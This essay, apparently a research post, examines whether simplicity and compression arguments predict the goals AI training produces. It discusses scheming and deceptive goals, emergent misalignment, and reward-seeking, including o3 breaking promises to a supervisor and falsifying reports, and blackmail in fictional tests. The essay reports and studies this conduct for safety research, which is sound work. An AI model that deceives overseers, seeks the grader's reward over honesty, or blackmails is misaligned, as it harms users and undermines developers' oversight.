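Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that the parody should count implementations. A simple function has many more of them than a complex one, because a short program leaves more bits that can be set to anything. If programs are 100 bits long and ignore whatever comes after the end of the rule, a 20-bit rule for addition leaves 80 free bits, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain it. A 90-bit list of memorised answers leaves 10, so only 2¹⁰ programs contain it. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise. Byrnes thinks it also predicts bad goals, because "The goal is", followed by anything, takes fewer bits to specify than "The goal is helpfulness".

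This answers the parody, but it also turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument. Another commenter asked what the counting adds if we weight each goal by its simplicity. We still have to know which goals are simple for a real network, a problem Belrose and Pope had already raised. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then we can't use intuitions about which goals are simple to infer which are likely.

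*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. In the puzzle, we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the space of goals.

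One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any description that wasn't designed to favour them. The essayist replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet natural selection gave legs to many intelligent animals. The essayist accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people actually train these systems. This seems reasonable, because even if good goals are rare, training also has to rule out many alternatives to find the rule for addition, which networks can learn.

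Belrose and Pope also reject the idea of a separate goal. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, which people may or may not find it useful to summarise as a goal. If they are right, Hubinger can't compare models by changing only the goal and holding everything else fixed. They add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. However, that bias depends partly on the activation function and the training data, and Hubinger's deceptive model could use its goal to work out when to switch, without storing a separate rule.

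Belrose and Pope estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same conditions, but a gap this large suggests that the theory doesn't constrain the answer much.

### What more training data would do

Marty and colleagues' crossover formula, N\* = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂), helps clarify what simplicity can and can't predict about goals. The more complex rule takes over once the bits it saves on the examples exceed the extra bits needed to state it. Marty and colleagues tested the formula on coloured digits. Nobody has tested it on goals, so applying it to them is an inference, and it requires treating a goal as a rule for predicting which actions training will reward.

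A proxy goal may earn the same reward as the intended goal on every training example but differ from it elsewhere. Switching between the two goals would then save nothing on any example, so compression pressure would favour the one with the shorter description, however small its advantage, and more data of the same kind would never change that. A deceptive goal is an extreme case, because it produces the right behaviour whenever the model classifies its situation as training.

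A deceptive goal can lose its advantage in simplicity if the reasoning it requires makes the model perform worse. If that reasoning added 0.001 bits of loss per example, it would cancel a 50-bit advantage after 50,000 examples. This supports Carlsmith's guess that the drawbacks of extra reasoning matter more than simplicity. But a model with computation to spare might do the extra reasoning without performing any worse.

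If graders make systematic mistakes, more data can make matters worse. Suppose that graders approve or reject each answer, and that a model could learn any of three goals:

| Goal | Bits to state | Agreement with graders | Bits wasted per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound polite | 20 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Do what people value | 120 | 98% | 0.14 |
| Do what these graders approve of | 1,120 | 100% | 0 |

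Politeness gives the shortest total description up to about 305 examples, and doing what people value gives the shortest between about 305 and 7,070. Beyond that, the shortest description also includes the graders' mistakes. Marty and colleagues saw a similar change when their networks had enough data to memorise watermarks and stopped using the shapes of the digits.

Wentworth described this kind of window, in which the data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to work out how people collected them. He warned that the window might not exist. In the example, it disappears if the graders' preferences take only 150 bits to state, because the model then goes straight from politeness to approval at about 277 examples. This could easily happen with a language model. It learns what people value and what sort of answers tired or hurried graders approve of from the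 same text, so after pretraining both goals may take few bits to state.

Random grading mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones, such as approving confident answers that are wrong. If a grader sometimes presses the wrong button at random, the mistakes have no pattern for a network to learn, so learning about the grader doesn't make the grades simpler to describe.

According to the formula, developers can favor the intended goal by finding cases where it differs from the proxy and grading those cases correctly. Suppose a proxy is 50 bits shorter than the intended goal, the most that Carlsmith's estimate allows, but gets one example in 1,000 wrong. The proxy then uses about 0.011 extra bits per example, so the formula favors the intended goal after about 4,400 examples, of which only four or five distinguish the two. Real networks could need many more, since Shah and colleagues' networks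 kept relying on a simple feature even though exceptions to it were far more common than one in 1,000.

These cases are also easier to find before a model understands that it is in training, because until then a model with a bad goal has no reason to hide it. So Carlsmith suggests testing models more intensively before then.

The numbers of bits in these examples are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The real numbers depend on which concepts a network already has and how easily training can connect them to its actions. "What people value" might take 20 bits to specify in one model and thousands in another, and we don't know whether it generally takes fewer bits than "what graders approve of". We can therefore use simplicity arguments to predict how certain changes to the data should affect a network's goals, but not yet to predict which goal it will learn.

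Researchers could start to measure how many bits each goal requires with the method that Marty and colleagues used for features. They could train some copies of a pretrained model to judge whether answers are honest, and others to judge whether a typical grader would approve of the same answers. Comparing how quickly the copies learn would show how many bits it takes to judge by each standard. Making a model act on that standard could take a quite different number of bits.

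## Experiments on the goals and values that training produces

Researchers can train a system on data that fits two goals equally well, then change the situation to find out which goal it learned. The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

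Both goals earned the same reward in training, so if compression determines what the agent learns, it should learn the one with the shorter description. "Go right" may well be shorter than "get the coin", because it doesn't require recognising a coin. But this explanation came after the result, which can also be explained without compression. Moving right leads to reward early in training, before the agent can tell coins from other objects.

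*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level when training was more varied, with coins that could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels. We would expect this from Marty and colleagues' crossover formula, because an agent that only went right would now miss some of the rewards.

An agent's goal can be hard to tell from its score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.5% of the time, and the ordinary trained agent did so only 3.6 percentage points more often. The difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

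### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Language models already have detailed concepts of good and bad behaviour when developers start to shape their goals, so they are a better test of the arguments about values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model often behaved badly when they asked it about other subjects too, and it answered no when they asked whether it was aligned with human values.

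The effect depended on the context of the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the control experiments, in which neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused it. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a lesson on security, so a model can fit those examples without changing its character. Hiding a security hole from someone who wants working code is harder to reconcile with being helpful.

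Betley and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery", so they weren't testing a prediction from compression theory. Later work found emergent misalignment in many models, even when fine-tuning changed very few weights. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause is still contested, and that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured effect.

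*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier papers had implied. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The broad effect occurs in many experiments, but its size and permanence can depend on details unrelated to values.

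### Is the broad solution simpler?

Suppose a model trains only on bad medical advice. "Give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical" fit the data equally well, but the second rule needs an extra condition. A compression account therefore favours the first, provided the model can express "bad advice" compactly.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner tested this more directly than the original experiments had. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

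To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to penalise changes elsewhere. They minimised

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on other subjects, such as finance. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, and the model can represent it. With a smaller λ, some models seemed narrow but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and Turner scaled up the change to their weights, so the penalty had only hidden the broad solution.

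They compared the two solutions in three setups. One added a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations at one layer. The others added small adjustments to that layer's weights, using a method called LoRA. They measured:

- **Efficiency.** They multiplied the whole adjustment by different factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller adjustment.
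- **Stability.** They replaced the adjustment x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of the original adjustment and adds 60% of the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased.
- **Reversion.** They took narrow models, removed the penalty and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned.

The first two measures are reasonable substitutes for description length. Under a bell-curve prior centred on no change, the number of bits needed to state an adjustment grows with the square of its size, so an adjustment 1.5 times as large takes 2.25 times as many bits. A solution that tolerates more noise also takes fewer bits to state, because its numbers need less precision. If it tolerates twice as much noise as another, each number can have one fewer binary digit, which saves 5,000 bits on a vector of 5,000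 numbers.

The broad solution is simpler by these measures, as the compression account predicts. But Soligo and Turner chose the measures after others had discovered the effect, and they didn't count bits or predict how much broad misalignment to expect.

### Simpler, or just a better fit?

The broad solution also had a lower loss on the training data. This makes the result harder to interpret, because gradient descent would favour the solution with the lower loss even without any pressure towards simplicity. A test that isolates the effect of compression pressure needs two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

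A commenter on the post asked why a model that misbehaves everywhere should be better at giving bad medical advice than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to detect medical questions and sometimes fails, and that the training loss penalises such failures heavily. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The narrow model gives it 60% in 95% of cases, but 0.1% in the other 5%, when it fails to detect that the question is medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 57%, but its average loss is also higher, at about 1.2 bits.

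The commenter wasn't convinced, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. They suggested instead that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. Simplicity would then matter because of how training proceeds, and the lower loss would be a consequence.

The penalty itself may also explain part of the difference. The narrow models had to satisfy two objectives, so we would expect them to do somewhat worse on the first. The reversion test helps check this by removing the second objective, and the models still didn't settle on a better narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a better narrow solution by trying 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject. They found no run with better general behaviour and a similar or lower training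 loss.

Whether the broad solution is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. It takes a smaller change to the weights than the narrow solution, but Soligo and Turner found that it changed the model's outputs about twice as much, on both medical and general questions. A code whose length grows with the change in outputs would therefore rank the two solutions differently from one whose length grows with the change in weights. They suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction in the model that has an unusually large effect on later layers.

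Two of their other results test the idea that a model learns the shortest description of its data:

First, they mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. This is hard to explain with a simple compression account, since "always give bad advice" is wrong about the other five sixths. If that rule needed 1 extra bit to encode each good example, the extra bits for a few thousand examples should easily exceed those needed to add the condition "if the question is medical". Perhaps the condition is hard to add by fine-tuning, or the model learned a compromise that made bad answers somewhat more likely everywhere. With one bad example to every 12 good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

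Second, training repeatedly on very few examples could produce a narrow model. The maximum was about 4 examples for the smallest LoRA adjustment and between 15 and 25 for a larger one. This fits the compression account better, because memorising four answers may take fewer bits than changing the model's character. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

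Another explanation, which doesn't depend on the length of a rule, is that training changes the model's persona. Soligo and Turner's examples came from GPT-4o, which they had instructed to give subtly harmful advice. Another commenter argued that a model can reproduce such data most easily by adopting the same general instruction, and that models need less data to change their personality than to learn an arbitrary condition. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* recounts that other researchers have found internal features corresponding to an "evil persona". A persona is a compact summary of many behaviours, so this explanation is compatible with compression, but the persona is compact because of the text the model learned from.

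Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give some support to that view. They used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would answer those questions afterward. This worked even with activations from the pretrained model, before its developers had trained it to follow instructions. Much of what seems to be decided during fine-tuning may therefore depend on associations the model formed earlier.

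### Is the models' concept of bad behaviour unlike ours?

Soligo and Turner were surprised because people don't normally group bad medical advice with praise for Hitler. The models' category of bad behaviour seems much broader, which might be an example of an alien concept of value. But people also infer general character from particular acts. Someone who discovered that a doctor was secretly harming patients would probably trust that doctor less with money.

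The models may therefore have learned a recognisable human concept, that of a bad person, and used it where people would have expected a bad habit. The researcher who replied to the commenter made a similar comparison, saying that a child who sees a parent repeatedly punch doctors might learn to hit people in general.

A fairer comparison would give people the same examples of advice and ask them to predict how the adviser would behave in other situations. If their predictions matched the models' behaviour, the experiments would show that fine-tuning can select a human concept its designers didn't intend. If people expected only bad medical advice, the models' concept would differ from the human one. It would help to use more than one kind of question, because Chlapanis and colleagues found that, for nouns such as "justice", models matched people much better on explicit ratings than in free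 answers.

### Models that follow the grader

In RL on language models, a grader scores each output, often by running automatic tests. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, partly because it is a simple goal. This argument came before the main measurements of reward-seeking, so here the appeal to simplicity was a prediction, although only of the direction of the results.

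Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a world where the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another.
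2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

Let f be the first style, G the grader and D the other authority. The gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the fraction of programs that use f. If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead of percentages, because a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can hardly become more common.

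The documents have to give the two authorities opposing preferences because a model may otherwise infer one authority's preference from the other's. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would support EU law, so it adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and both directions. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. Gaps among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so later versions weren't simply more responsive to everything they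 had read. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The differences were larger when the choice concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
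|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version's behavior also depended much more on the grader in a second task, where it could falsify reports to regulators. Its honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other tests, it identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may not have fully overcome this. The team also tested two models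 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The method assumes that models have concepts of a grader, a user and a developer that match those in the documents. Højmark and colleagues argue that these are natural abstractions for any capable model, because each has an important role in the model's situation. The validation supports this for the grader and the leadership, but it doesn't establish that a model sorts the people around it into exactly the categories we would use.

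### What the reward-seeking results say about simplicity

Compression isn't needed to explain why RL makes models more responsive to graders, because RL reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. Where the grader makes mistakes, following the grader earns more reward than doing what developers intended. Simplicity matters mainly when both earn the same reward.

The timing is also a problem, because networks usually learn simpler rules first. We might expect a simple goal to appear early and then level off, but o3's reward-seeking tended to grow throughout the run. One could reply that a model must first learn what graders reward, and that following their preferences becomes worthwhile only with enough training. In the earlier example with polite answers, the graders' exact preferences took the most bits to state and were the last to prevail. But *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking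 as simple. If a theory can fit both an early appearance and a gradual rise, it doesn't help much in predicting when reward-seeking will appear, unless someone measures beforehand how many bits each goal takes to state.

RL with automatic graders doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. This was a smaller project from a training course, and Olmo 3's RL may have differed from o3's in ways that matter.

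### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare, but the rarer it is at first, the more variety it takes.

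A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the odds of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. A trick that works in only one environment starts 1,000 times as common as a general strategy. If all the steps use that environment, the odds of both grow about 21,000-fold, and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the steps are divided equally among ten environments, the odds of the trick grow only 2.7-fold, while those of the general strategy still grow 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

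Description length leads to the same prediction. If each trick takes 100 bits and the general strategy takes 500, separate tricks are shorter in total for fewer than five environments, and the general strategy is shorter for more than five. But the first calculation doesn't depend on length, so it would favor a complicated strategy as much as a simple one if both worked everywhere and started out equally common. An experiment that only varied the number of environments therefore couldn't show whether compression or repeated reinforcement was responsible. Researchers would need to compare strategies that work in equally many environments but differ in length.

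This also explains why variety helped in CoinRun but might cause trouble in language models. Moving the coin made "go right" fail, while the intended goal still earned reward. But following the grader earns reward in every environment with a grader the model understands. Adding environments doesn't discourage this unless the grader can distinguish a good action from one taken to get a high score.

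### Good behaviour can stay narrow

If training always favoured the most general solution, a model that learned to behave well in some ethical dilemmas should behave well in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Their main tests were fictional situations in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets:

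| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

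The last dataset differed most from the tests, because in it the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on it worked as well as training on the much larger set, and produced the best overall behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on situations like the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

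This result seems to conflict with emergent misalignment, in which about 6,000 examples of bad advice were enough to make a model broadly bad. Here, training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour did little to make a model broadly good. This may be because the good examples were less surprising. Sonnet 4 already behaved well 78% of the time, so the fact that the AI behaved well in an example carries only about 0.36 bits of information. If a model would give bad medical advice only 1% of the time, the fact that it did so carries 6.6 bits. The good examples would then put much less pressure on the model to find a new general rule. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

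Kutasov and colleagues think the model learned more from reasons than from actions. When they made the advice data, they had Claude rewrite each response to follow the company's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This is consistent with a compression account, because one set of principles can summarise many pieces of advice. But the account didn't predict these rates, and a more direct explanation is that the rewritten responses taught the model to consider ethics before it acted.

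After models trained on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, their rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about the tests. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further RL.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could learn different values if they had previously been trained on documents about different specifications of good behaviour. The examples of good behaviour in alignment training therefore didn't determine the values on their own. This fits Wentworth's idea that training can point to a concept the model already has, since the earlier documents could make one interpretation easier to point to than another. It also fits the simpler view that earlier training changes later learning. *toy models of initialisation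 effects on rl dynamics* describes one way this could happen, a rich-get-richer process that doesn't require a preference for short descriptions.

Models can also learn values that apply only in some contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in a story was not named Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. "Behave well if you are Claude" is a conditional rule like "give bad advice if the question is medical", yet ordinary training seems to have produced something close to it. A bias toward unconditional rules is therefore too weak to make good values general by default.

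*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more success, using AI agents to develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a known problem, and the agents could try many versions and keep those that scored best. A fix for deception that also works on a new test of deception has generalised less broadly than a general concern for honesty would.
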